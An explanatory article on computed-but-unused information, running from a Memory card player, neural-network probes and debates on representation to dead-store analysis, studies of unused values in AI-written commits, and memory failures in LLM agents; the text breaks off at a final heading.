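# Information that is computed but never used, in AI-written code and in neural networks

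## What it means for stored information to go unused

A computer system can hold a correct piece of information and behave exactly as it would without it. In ordinary software, this happens when a program saves a value that no later code uses. In a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted by training on many examples, it happens when an early stage of the calculation produces a quantity that does not affect the later stages. Both cases matter to people who check AI systems, because they may find a piece of information in the code a system writes, or in measurements of its internal states, and wrongly conclude that the system's decisions depend on it.

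### A card player and its table

The card game Memory gives a small example. Velleman and Warrington (2012) analysed the one-player version in *Matching expectations*. The player shuffles n pairs of picture cards and lays them face down. On each move, the player turns over two cards, removes them if they match, and turns them face down again if they don't. The aim is to clear the cards in as few moves as possible. The following Python program plays this version.

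```python
import random

def play(cards):
    table = {}
    left = list(range(len(cards)))
    moves = 0
    while left:
        i, j = random.sample(left, 2)
        table[i], table[j] = cards[i], cards[j]
        if cards[i] == cards[j]:
            left.remove(i); left.remove(j)
        moves += 1
    return moves
```

The list `cards` holds the picture at each position, and `left` holds the positions still in play. On every move the program picks two of those positions at random and writes both pictures into `table`. Every entry is correct, since the cards never change places, and by the end of the game the table covers the whole deck. But no line of the program reads the table. Adding `table.clear()` at the end of the loop, or filling the table with false pictures, would not change which cards the program turns over or their order, as long as the random seed (the starting number that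 fixes the sequence of random picks) stays the same.

A player who keeps the table but chooses cards at random matches the second card to the first with probability 1/(2k − 1) when k pairs are left. Removing one pair therefore takes 2k − 1 moves on average, and the whole game takes 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² moves, or 100 for ten pairs. With the same table, the best strategy is to take any pair whose two positions are already listed. If there is none, the player turns over an unseen card, then takes its partner if the table lists it and tries another unseen card if not. Velleman and Warrington proved that this strategy needs about 1.61n moves on average and never more than 2n − 1. For ten pairs, the average is roughly 16 moves, about a sixth of the random player's, and the maximum is 19.

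A player that consults its table can turn over fewer cards if the table is larger. In *Time-Space Tradeoffs for the Memory Game*, Chakrabarti and Chen (2017) measured memory in bits (S) and play in cards turned over (T). They proved that, for a player that can only compare pictures for equality, S × T must grow at least as fast as n² log n, so halving the memory roughly doubles the cards turned over. They also gave a simple strategy that reaches this bound. With room for one card, it turns over on the order of n² cards. The random player, whose table has room for the whole deck, averages 2n², which is about the same as a player with room for one card.

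### The same situation in a network

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which does the same kind of calculation with different weights. At every layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Researchers also call these numbers activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes the hidden state at any layer as the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. A quantity that an early layer writes can therefore remain in the hidden state until the last layer, whether or not anything responds to it.

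A network that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable might have a hidden state of only two numbers, h = (a, b), where a is the balance of praise over criticism and b is how many words longer than average the review is. The network outputs sign(a), which is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. A short, warm review might give h = (2, −40) and the output 1. Changing b to zero leaves the output at 1, but changing a to −2 makes it −1.

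A direction is a fixed vector in the space of hidden states, and the extent of a hidden state along it can encode a property of the input. In the example, length lies along the direction (0, 1). Researchers usually do not know the direction beforehand, so they look for it with a linear probe. They run the network on many inputs whose lengths they know, save the hidden states, leave the network itself frozen, and fit the formula

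prediction = w·h + c

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and c is a constant. If the average review has 200 words, then w = (0, 1) and c = 200 give the exact word count every time. For a yes-or-no property the probe checks whether the result falls above or below a threshold. So length passes the probe perfectly, and deleting it changes nothing. Barez and colleagues warn of exactly this possibility in full-sized models, where a hidden state may contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation accesses.

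### Five conditions

When people say that a system "has" or "contains" information, they tend to conflate five conditions. In the first four rows below, each example meets the condition in its row but fails the one in the next row.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The stored value varies with the property | An encrypted file, for someone without the key |
| Decodable | A probe recovers the property better than suitable baselines | b, when the output is sign(a) |
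| Read | A later step takes the value as input | b, when the output is sign(a + 0·b) |
| Used | Changing the value alone changes the output | A map whose owner holds the compass backwards |
| Used well | The effect on the output serves the task | The table, under the best card strategy |

Whether information is present depends only on statistics. The usual measure is mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. Y carries information about X whenever I(X; Y) is above zero, even if nothing uses that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any mind to interpret them. Because a statistical relationship is enough, information is easy to find. Yetman (2025) observes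 in *Representation in large language models* that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it.

Whether information can be decoded depends on the decoder. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the retina as an example. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract that identity until later stages of the visual system have reworked the signal. Those stages make the identity easier to extract without adding any information about the object.

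A successful probe shows that the hidden state carries information about a property. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* relies on the fact that a probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than the uncertainty that the hidden state leaves about the property. For example, a yes-or-no property that holds half the time has an initial uncertainty of 1 bit, so a probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits shows that the hidden state carries at least 0.8 bits about it. A failed probe does not set a corresponding upper limit. If a hidden state holds two numbers, x and y, each either 1 or −1, and the network outputs their product, then whether x and y agree always determines the output. Yet no linear probe can separate the cases where they agree from the cases where they disagree. The five conditions therefore do not form a strict hierarchy,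 because a property can drive behaviour even when a linear probe fails to detect it.

Checking whether a later step reads a value is informative in source code but reveals almost nothing in a network. Searching the card program for `table` shows that it appears only where the program writes to it. A network layer typically multiplies the whole hidden state by a grid of weights, so it reads every number. If the film-review rule is written as sign(1·a + 0·b), the network reads b but multiplies it by zero, so the output is the same as before. Programs can do this too. The line `score = matches + 0 * len(table)` reads the table, but no table could change the score.

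A program or network uses a stored value if changing that value, with everything else held fixed, would change the output. This is simple to check when each value is stored separately. In a real hidden state, the same numbers encode many properties at once, and an edit meant to change one property may also change others. Researchers therefore need to choose the intervention as carefully as the probe.

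A stored item can affect behaviour even when the information in it isn't used. Yetman's map, for example, could soak up spilled milk regardless of what it shows. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about frogs, which snap at small moving things. A stroke might disturb this response, but that would show little about what the damaged cells encode. Stimulating the right neurons so that the frog snaps at a worm that isn't there would show a good deal. The more telling test therefore replaces one meaningful value with another and checks whether the output changes to match. For a card player, that means supplying the table from a different deck and checking whether the player goes to the positions that table gives for the pairs.

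A program can use stored information and still use it badly. Imagine a card player that consults its table and, whenever it has turned over a card whose partner the table lists, picks some other card. Once the table covers all the remaining cards, and two or more pairs are left, this player will never make a match and the game will never end. Emptying the table would let it finish. Harding tests for use by checking whether removing the information makes the output worse by the task's own measure, and this table would fail that test although it controls nearly every move. Yetman allows for such cases, as when a person who reads a map with the compass reversed reliably gets lost by means of the map. It seems better to distinguish unused information from misused information, because the remedies differ. A program that never consults its table needs a line of code that reads it, while this player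 already has one and needs a different rule for choosing cards.

### Which inputs, and which output

The film-review network does not use b, because it outputs sign(a) for every input. If it instead output sign(a) when the absolute value of a is at least 1, and sign(b) otherwise, deleting b would still change nothing on a thousand reviews with a clear tone. But on a lukewarm review with a = 0.2, the output would be sign(b). A researcher who tested only the clear reviews would wrongly conclude that the network does not use length.

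Whether stored information is used also depends on the task. Baker and colleagues describe a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't help the rat find its way through, so a brain state that records it is idle during that task. If the rat looks for a place to climb out, the texture matters. Under Harding's definition, a hidden state represents a property only relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that this leaves out part of what a representation explains. Having a map of Toronto helps to explain a walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it equally helps to explain a walk between any other two points in the city, and a description tied to one route misses that. This is a fair point about explanation, but a test on one task is still evidence only about that task, and a more general claim needs tests on other tasks.

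Stored information that is unused now may be used later. Baker and colleagues mention a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone. The phrase plays almost no part in how the person responds to the spoken language until they learn the language.

Whether information is used also depends on which output is meant. If `print(table)` is added as the last line of the loop, the table affects what appears on the screen but still does not affect any move. A programmer reading the screen could use the table to find the pairs. Baker and colleagues discuss such outside users, including scientists who record brain activity for their own purposes. Similarly, b is useful to a researcher who reads it with a probe, even though the film-review decision does not depend on it.

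### Whether an unused state is a representation

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists all call internal states representations, but they disagree about whether a state that is never used counts as one. Baker and colleagues sort uses of the term into three levels: representation as information, as usable information, and as information in actual use.

The most permissive usage of "representation" counts any state that carries information. On this view a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Harding remarks that in machine learning the word is often just a synonym for a network's intermediate activations. This usage lets computer scientists study the mathematical properties of hidden states without first agreeing on what a representation is, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. When someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image and reaches to the wrong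 side of a cup, their visual system seems to have misrepresented where the cup is, yet it carries as much information about the cup as before. The permissive usage also doesn't determine what a state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of surface texture at the same time.

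A middle position requires that information be relevant to some goal, in a format that a later stage could use, or both. Much work with probes takes this position. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) states the strong form of the assumption behind such work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. There are decent reasons to require only that information be usable, even if it is never used. The foreign phrase helps explain how a person learns the language, well before it affects any conversation. Engineers who adapt a trained network to a new task need the right information in an accessible form, whether or not the original network ever relied on it. However, under this position, whether a state qualifies depends on the researcher's choice of decoder and task, and a state that qualifies may do nothing in the system where it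 occurs.

Those who require actual use want the word "representation" to explain behaviour. For Harding, saying that a system represents a property should support the claim "if it had not represented this, it would have failed", and a successful probe shows only that the information is available to use. Yetman argues that a weaker standard would make nearly everything a representation of nearly everything. A street map would represent the factory's ink as well as the streets, though nobody uses the ink to navigate. A well-known case from neuroscience meets the stricter standard. When experimenters intervene on a region of monkeys' brains called MT, the animals' judgements about the direction of moving dots change. Other regions may carry information about the same motion without having this effect.

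Under the stricter usage, misrepresentation can also help to explain a network's mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that compares pairs of items, in which one internal variable tracks whether the second two inputs are the same. If that part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, and the network then gives the wrong label, the misrepresentation helps to explain the mistake. An error in the number b could never explain a wrong output, because b does not affect the output.

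The strict view makes representation harder to prove. Causal evidence is hard to get, particularly from brains, and a state's effect on behaviour does not by itself settle what the state is about. Decades after experimenters found the cells that trigger a frog's strike, researchers still dispute whether those cells represent food or small moving objects.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think it is too early to choose one meaning of "representation". Cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Scientists nevertheless say the cells represent only light, because only that response is part of the explanation of seeing. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that where nobody yet knows what form the right explanations will take, researchers have to accept some ambiguity in the term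 to continue their work. The philosopher Rosa Cao, in a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), did not mind neuroscientists using the term loosely. She objected to switching from the loose sense to the demanding one and pretending to have an explanation.

That complaint seems to deserve the most weight. All the parties can accept that a probe reads b perfectly in the film-review network and that deleting b changes nothing. They disagree about what the word "representation" is for, and no experiment on the network will settle that. Baker and colleagues therefore advise computer scientists to state which sense they mean. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which of the three levels matched how they think about representations, and which matched how they use the term in print. Some thought in terms of actual use but published in terms of usability, and nobody did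 the reverse. The poll was informal, but it fits the worry that researchers often have causal roles in mind when their published evidence concerns only what a decoder can extract.

The word "feature" also has a stricter and a looser sense. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so the direction that encodes length in the film-review network would not count. In the looser sense, a feature is anything a probe can pick out, so a network can have features it does not use.

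## Unused values in AI-written code: how they are found and how common they are

Programmers look for unused values in large code bases with static analysis, which checks source code for defects without running it. The standard technique is live-variable analysis. A variable is live at a given point in a program if the program may read its current value before overwriting it. An assignment to a variable that isn't live immediately afterwards is a dead store. Compilers use the same analysis to make programs faster by removing calculations whose results are never read.

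### Live-variable analysis

The function below saves a record to disk, along with a backup copy if the caller supplies one. The function `write` returns True if it succeeds and False if it fails.

```python
def save(record, copy):
    ok = write(record)    # 1
    if copy:              # 2
        write(copy)       # 3
    ok = True             # 4
    return ok             # 5
```

A text search for `ok` shows that line 5 reads it, so at first sight nothing goes unused. But the value that line 1 stores never reaches line 5. Finding this takes two facts about each line n: use[n], the variables whose values the line reads, and def[n], the variables it assigns. From these the analysis works out in[n], the variables that are live just before the line, and out[n], the variables that are live just after it:

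in[n] = use[n] ∪ (out[n] − def[n])

out[n] = the union of in[s] over all successors s of n

A variable is live before a line if the line reads it, or if it is live after the line and the line doesn't overwrite it. It is live after a line if it is live before at least one of the line's successors, the lines that can run next. Since liveness depends on later lines, the easiest way to find the live variables at each line is to start from the end.

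| Line | use | def | out | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ok | none | none | ok |
| 4 | none | ok | ok | none |
| 3 | copy | none | none | copy |
| 2 | copy | none | copy | copy |
| 1 | record | ok | copy | record, copy |

Nothing runs after line 5, so out[5] is empty. Line 5 reads `ok`, so in[5] contains `ok`. Line 4 overwrites `ok` without reading it, so in[4] is empty. Line 2 can lead to line 3 or line 4, so out[2] combines in[3] and in[4] and contains only `copy`. Out[1] therefore also contains only `copy`. Line 1 assigns `ok`, but `ok` is not in out[1], so line 1 is a dead store, and the function reports success even when the disk is full.

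The result changes if line 4 moves inside the `if` block. Line 2 can then lead straight to line 5, so out[2] contains `ok`, and the value from line 1 is live. The analysis no longer reports it, although the function still returns True whenever there is a backup copy. Because of the union, a warning means that no path through the code reads the value, while the absence of a warning means only that some path might.

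Code with loops has no single end to start from, so the analysis begins with every set empty and applies the two equations repeatedly until no set changes. This always finishes because the sets can only grow and a program has a finite number of variables.

### What the analysis misses

The card-playing program that fills a table and then picks cards at random would pass live-variable analysis. Writing an entry into `table` requires looking up the variable `table`, so that line counts as a use and the variable stays live throughout the loop. The analysis tracks variables, but this program's information is in the entries of a dictionary, so the analysis doesn't detect that the entries are never used.

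Object fields cause a similar problem. If a method stores a value in `self.verdict`, a method in another file may read it, and a checker that looks at one function at a time has to allow for that. In *Using Redundancies to Find Errors*, Xie and Engler (2002) built a dead-store checker for the Linux operating system and limited it to local variables that nothing else in the program could refer to. This reduced false alarms, but the checker ignored everything stored in shared structures.

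Writing a value to a log or a database also counts as reading it, even if nobody ever opens the log. Xie and Engler found that Linux programmers often saved a value only to pass it to a debugging command, so the value looked unused when debugging was switched off. The researchers had to switch the commands back on to get rid of the warnings. The same assignment can therefore count as used or unused depending on a debugging setting, although the value doesn't affect the program's decisions either way.

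The analysis also does not check whether a read has any effect. The line `score = matches + 0 * len(table)` keeps `table` live, as would a read inside a branch that can never run. In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a program that sets `b = math.floor(a)` and then has a branch for the case `a < b`. Rounding down never produces a larger number, so the branch is unreachable, but none of the Python and Java tools they tried recognised this. They put together 62 such patterns, most of which neither compilers nor programmers' editors detected.

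A tool can catch some of these cases by recording every write and read while the program runs, then listing the values that were never read. Unlike a check of local variables, this can cover dictionary entries and object fields. Xie and Engler considered such tools weaker than static analysis for finding bugs, because they cover only the paths that a run takes. Tests rarely run error-handling code, for example. Xie and Engler also expected many false alarms, since a value that goes unread in one run may be essential in another.

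A more direct approach is to change the value, as in the example of filling the card player's table with false pictures. The tester runs the program with a fixed input and random seed and saves the output. The tester then repeats the run, replaces one stored value immediately after the program writes it, and compares the two outputs. This exposes unused values that live-variable analysis misses, such as one that the program multiplies by zero. It also exposes values that the program only writes to a log, as long as the tester excludes the log from the comparison.

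The replacement has to be a value that the program could have stored. Putting a word where the program expects a number may crash it, which shows that the program reads the value but doesn't show much about how it uses the information. One difference in the output proves that the program uses the value, but identical outputs are only weak evidence that it doesn't until the tester has tried several replacements and rarer inputs, such as the lukewarm film reviews.

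### Why an unused value can point to a bug

Xie and Engler reasoned that a dead store suggests a mistake, because programmers generally write a line of code thinking it does something useful. Programmers have often regarded dead stores as untidiness, and compilers remove them without reporting them. In Xie and Engler's view, the analyses inside compilers had "been silently finding errors since their invention".

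Xie and Engler tested the idea on about 1.6 million lines of Linux. Their dead-store checker found more errors than all their other checkers combined. They counted 129 bugs and 26 false alarms among the warnings they inspected, and left another 1,840 uninspected. In a longer 2003 version of the paper, they reported that 126 of the 129 bugs involved a value the program had discarded by accident. In the other three, the code that should have read the value never ran, for instance because a loop always stopped after its first pass.

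A typical case came from the networking code. If a signal interrupts a certain function while it is waiting, the function stores an error code in the variable `err`, which should tell the calling program to try again. It then returns 0, which means success, instead of the value in `err`. The function works correctly most of the time, but after an interruption the calling program carries on as if the operation had gone through.

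The maintainers of today's checking tools give much the same reason for reporting dead stores. The JavaScript example in GitHub's *Useless assignment to local variable*, a rule for its CodeQL analysis tool, is a function that sends a message, saves the status code in `result`, and never checks it. The corrected version raises an error if `result` is −1. GitHub's C# examples include an unread result from a function that tries to convert text to a number. SonarSource's *Unused assignments should be removed* describes computing a value and immediately throwing it away as "a serious logic error". According to ESLint's *no-useless-assignment*, the programmer may have forgotten to use the value or typed the wrong variable name. Chen and colleagues show a mistake similar to the second, in which a Python function prepares a string called `s3` but, because of stray quotation marks, stores the literal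 text "s3" instead.

But many dead stores are harmless. Careful programmers often give a variable a safe starting value, such as zero, and overwrite it before using it. Xie and Engler ranked warnings about these starting values lowest, and CERT, which publishes secure-coding standards, makes an exception for them because reading a variable that has no value yet would be worse. Deleting a dead store is also not always safe. GitHub advises keeping a function call that has other effects, even if nothing uses its result. Xie and Engler found a commercial program that read the same memory location into the same variable twice in a row. The memory belonged to a hardware device and each read sent the device a command, so the second read was not the copying mistake it appeared to be. The real bug was that nobody had marked the memory as special, so a better compiler might have removed one of the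 reads.

Even harmless redundancies were associated with serious bugs in the same file. Xie and Engler checked 2,055 Linux files against a list of serious bugs they had gathered earlier, such as deadlocks and security holes. They found at least one serious bug in 372 (39%) of the 945 files with a dead store, unreachable code or a pointless condition, compared with 179 (16%) of the 1,110 files without any of these. Xie and Engler attribute the difference to confused programmers, who tend to make more than one kind of mistake. File length may also explain part of it, since longer files have more room for both kinds of problem and the comparison did not adjust for length.

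This reasoning may not carry over to AI-written code, because it depends on what a human programmer meant to do. A language model may write a variable because similar programs usually have one, in which case the unused variable is weak evidence of a lost result. Unused variables might still correlate with serious bugs, but showing that would require a comparison like the Linux one on code written by models.

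### A count across 302,600 AI-written commits

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). It covers 302,579 commits (saved sets of code changes) from 6,299 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, the site's measure of popularity. Each commit's records named an AI tool, for example as a co-author or through a bot's login. The study covers code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the five assistants with more than 10,000 such commits each (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin).

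The researchers ran static analysis on the changed files before and after each commit. They paired warnings with the same rule and message at about the same line, so that a warning that had only shifted by a few lines would not count as new. They counted an unpaired warning in the later version as introduced if the commit had changed its line, and a warning that had disappeared as fixed. They then searched the latest version of each project for the same warnings, using the surrounding code to recognise them.

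Two of the researchers checked random samples by hand. They could still examine 99 of 100 sampled commits, all of which were attributed to the right AI tool. They also checked 99 warnings and judged 85.9% to be real issues. In 84.8% of cases, they agreed with the automatic label for whether the issue had survived. The paper reports 100% recall for detecting issues, but the sample contained only warnings the tools had produced, so it could not reveal any issues the tools had missed.

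The third version of the paper, dated 13 October 2026, reports 484,366 issues in 27,677 commits, or 9.1% of all commits studied. The rate for each assistant was between 7.5% and 14.8%. One passage in the results gives this range as 17.4% to 29.1%, which is impossible if the overall rate is 9.1% and may be left over from an earlier draft. Three kinds of unused code are among the most frequent issues in the third version.

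| Issue | Language | Number | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused variables or parameters | JavaScript and TypeScript | 28,272 | 5.8% |
| Unused arguments | Python | 24,357 | 5.0% |
| Unused imports | Python | 17,376 | 3.6% |

Together they account for 70,005 issues, about one in seven. The full total is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues list only the five most frequent rules for each language, and unused local variables in Python are not among them.

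Some unused values matter more than others. An unused import loads a library that the file doesn't need, and stores nothing about the task. An unused argument is often unavoidable, since a framework may require every function of a certain type to accept the same arguments. But if a function accepts `dry_run=True`, which should make it only show what it would delete, and ignores the argument, it will delete the files.

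The counting method is also particularly prone to missing unused values. If a commit deletes the only line that reads a variable but leaves the assignment, the assignment becomes a dead store. The study doesn't count this issue as introduced, because the commit didn't change the assignment's line. The 70,005 therefore likely omits dead stores that build up as an assistant rewrites the code around them.

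None of these numbers measures how often the unused value was the one the program should have used. Liu and colleagues describe a change Claude wrote for Stirling-PDF, a PDF editor, that looped over the contents of a zip file as pairs of a file name and an entry. The code needed only the entry, so the variable `filename` went unused, and a maintainer removed it the next day with no loss to the program. An analysis tool would give much the same warning for the Linux function that stored the correct error code in `err` but returned 0. To tell harmless leftovers from bugs at scale, researchers would have to sample unused values, work out what each one was for, and test whether the program works better when it uses them.

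AI assistants also clean up code. The AI-authored commits introduced 432,748 code smells and fixed 439,817. Code smells, which include unused code, are flaws that make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily make it wrong. The commits fixed only 7,069 (1.6%) more smells than they introduced, which seems too small a difference to mean much. The counting method alone might explain it, because fixes counted wherever the warning had been, while new issues counted only on changed lines. The commits introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 new security issues for each one fixed.

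Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the project. This figure covers all types of issue, and the paper gives no separate rate for unused values. The rate doesn't fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% after nine months. An issue also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so the share that anyone deliberately fixed is smaller than 77.3%.

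Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones because many programmers use AI without recording it, so a set of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. Without this comparison, the study cannot show whether AI assistants leave more unused code than people do.

### Smaller studies and human code

Other researchers have compared models on set tasks. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and checked the results with SonarQube, a tool made by their employer, Sonar. Dead, unused or redundant code made up 15% to 43% of code smells, depending on the model. This share also rises when a model's code has fewer smells of other kinds, so the last column below combines the shares with the study's totals to give a rate per thousand lines of code.

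| Model | Tests passed | Share of code smells | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 14.8% | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 17.4% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 26.3% | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 34.8% | 8.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 42.7% | 12.8 |

The models that passed more tests wrote less dead code per line, and the model that passed the fewest wrote almost five times as much as the one that passed the most. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and all of them are well behind current ones. Sabra and colleagues suggest that the dead-code category also includes empty classes, which are named containers for code with nothing inside, and so no value that the program could have used. GPT-4o's code produced 531 warnings for empty classes and OpenCoder-8B's produced 661, which would be about two-fifths of the category for each model.

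Code from more recent models shows a related pattern. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written Python with code from GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and two other models on 2,735 tasks. Overall, the human and model code were about equally readable. But when the researchers went through pairs of programs by hand, they noticed "redundant variables" in the models' code, where several variables do the same job. These are not dead stores, because a program that copies `x` into `y` and returns `y` reads both. The paper does not report how often redundant variables occurred.

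Some unneeded code is removed before it reaches a finished product. In *What to Cut?* (2026), Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues followed 12,343 Python functions that AI agents had submitted in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. All of the pull requests were eventually accepted, but by then 323 of the functions (2.6%) had been removed. Most pull requests were accepted without any revision, and among those that were revised, 9.9% of the functions were removed. These percentages don't measure how much of the code was unused. Watanabe and colleagues note that a function may be removed because the requirements changed or because the project already had something similar, and they did not establish the reasons.

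One of the deleted functions shows how hard such code is to recognise in isolation. It was a short, clearly written function that tidied up a list of records about software containers. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether reviewers would keep it, the model predicted that they would, and praised its naming and the way it copied the data before changing it. Those qualities don't show whether the rest of the program needs the function.

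People wrote plenty of unused code long before they had AI assistants, but the figures for human programmers are not comparable with the rates for the five models, which come from a different tool with a much wider category. Chen and colleagues found dead code in more than 45.3% of the Java programs in CodeNet, a collection of people's answers to online programming problems. Nobody reviews those answers, so the rate is probably higher than in professional software. Xie and Engler's Linux checker produced 1,995 warnings, or about 1.2 per thousand lines, after they had set it to ignore many kinds of variable.

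### Possible causes

Sabra and colleagues suggest that models write unused code because they have a limited view of the project. Checking whether a function is needed may require searching every file, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This is a reasonable explanation for uncalled functions in a large project, but it fits their own results less well. Each task in their study produced a single file, averaging 83 lines for Claude Sonnet 4 and 27 for OpenCoder-8B. A model can easily read that much at once, and the model with the shortest files had the highest rate of dead code. A limited view also does not explain unused local variables, since any code that could read one must be in the same function.

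Sabra and colleagues also suggest that a model may write an empty class as part of a familiar pattern and then never fill it in. This fits with Chen and colleagues' point that models learn from public code, much of which contains dead code that is not marked as dead. A model that imitates such code would probably reproduce some of the dead code.

Repeated editing is another likely source of unused values. An assistant might first write a function that calculates a discount and applies it to a price. If the user then asks for a fixed price, the assistant may change the last line and leave the calculation in place. People also leave unused code behind in this way. A researcher could test this explanation fairly easily by running a dead-store checker after every edit in a session and comparing the final program with one that the same model wrote in a single attempt.

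None of the studies above tested a cause. Sabra and colleagues call their explanations "potential contributing factors", and Chen and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without dead code. More than one explanation could be correct. For example, imitation could account for most unused variables in short programs, while editing and a limited view could matter more in large projects.

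### Checks that are computed but not enforced

Unused values are most worrying when they are the results of checks. A program may test whether a user has permission to do something, or whether some data is valid, and then go ahead regardless of the result. Liu and colleagues do not count these cases separately from other unused variables, so their figures don't show how common they are.

The study does describe a similar case in ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages. Claude Code rewrote the part that loads information about each saved page and included an instruction to catch every error and do nothing about it, so the program discards the signal that loading has failed. The project fixed this within hours. Catching errors too broadly was the most common issue in the study, with 41,374 cases, but many programs that do this go on to report the error, so this isn't a count of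 ignored failures. Sabra and colleagues classified between 9% and 19% of each model's bugs as misuse of library functions, which can include ignoring a function's return value.

An unenforced permission check could look like this:

```python
def delete_file(user, path):
    allowed = may_delete(user, path)
    log.info("allowed: %s", allowed)
    os.remove(path)
```

The function works out the correct answer, logs it, and deletes the file whatever the answer is. Without the third line, `allowed` would be a dead store, and any of the tools above should report it. With that line, the variable is live, so a dead-store checker reports nothing. The log could reassure a person who reads it, because it shows that the check ran every time. A tester can reveal the problem by setting `allowed` to False. If the file still disappears, the check has no effect on the deletion.

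Xie and Engler suggested looking for checks that appear to protect nothing. Programmers don't normally check permissions for no reason, so such a check deserves an explanation. They tried this with Linux code that tested the size of numbers from untrusted sources and then seemed to do nothing dangerous with them. They found about ten cases. Nine were harmless, but the tenth was a security hole, because the number did reach a dangerous operation by a route that their analysis had missed.

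The same fault can occur in code that trains a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which often combines several terms, such as the network's error on the examples and a penalty for large weights. A script might calculate and plot both terms but pass only the error to the code that adjusts the weights. Live-variable analysis would not flag the penalty as unused, because plotting it counts as reading it. A tester can multiply the penalty by 1,000, repeat one training step with the same data and random seed, and compare the resulting weights. If they are exactly the same, and the penalty was not zero or constant at that step, the script is not applying it.

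## Agent programs that record evidence and do not consult it

An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as moving through a game or editing code, and sees the result of each one. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so many agents rely on an agent program, ordinary code that records observations and supplies them to the model later. Models often write this code themselves. Agent programs can have the same faults as other software, such as dead stores and ignored checks. But even when a program keeps a perfect record and offers a working search tool, the record may go unused because the model never calls the tool.

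### Five stages from observation to action

Evidence must pass through five stages before it affects what an agent does. Suppose an agent playing Memory has just turned over a fox, and the other fox is at position 12. To complete the pair from memory, the agent must have seen position 12 earlier (observed), and the program must have saved the picture with its position (stored). The model must then get that entry back (retrieved), choose position 12 because of it (entered into the decision), and give a valid command to turn over the card (executed).

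| Stage that fails | What a spectator sees | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A wrong second card | No earlier flip of position 12 |
| Stored | A wrong second card | An earlier flip, but no correct entry for it |
| Retrieved | A wrong second card | A correct entry, but no search, or a search that returns something else |
| Entered into the decision | A wrong second card | "Fox, position 12", followed by a different choice |
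| Executed | No card turns over | The right choice in an invalid command |

Someone who watched the run and remembered it well could rule out the first explanation, but would need the log to separate the next three. Even with the log, they could easily blame the wrong stage. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a test in which a model read the full memory record behind each of 215 wrong answers and named the stage at fault. In 74% of cases, it first blamed the answer stage. Excluding yes-or-no questions, repairs based on these diagnoses fixed 32% of the failures, while answering again step by step fixed 31%. A version that checked one stage at a time fixed 60%.

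Another way to find the faulty stage is to do its work by hand and see whether the answer improves. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) did this by giving the model the exact stored items that contained the answer. For a system that searches chunks of past text, accuracy rose from 0.53–0.56 to 0.88–0.95, so most of its errors came from retrieval. A system that kept notes lost most of its information while writing them. *MemAudit* (2026) compares normal retrieval with access to the entire store and reports that the store often held evidence normal retrieval could not reach.

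*Know It, Act on It* (2026) applies the same idea to the decision stage. If an agent recommends a spring picnic in an open field to a user with a pollen allergy, even when the prompt states the allergy, retrieval is not the cause. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives without any memory, and counts the memory as "ignored" if the answer stays the same. This is equivalent to clearing the card player's table and checking whether its moves change.

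Failures after retrieval seem to be common. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that in three memory systems, 61–62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. However, some of its questions include evidence that conflicts with a memory, so the model may have erred by trusting the memory too much. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that as memory systems improved, a growing share of failures came from agents not using evidence they had retrieved, although failed retrieval was still the largest category.

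### How a model writes its own memory program

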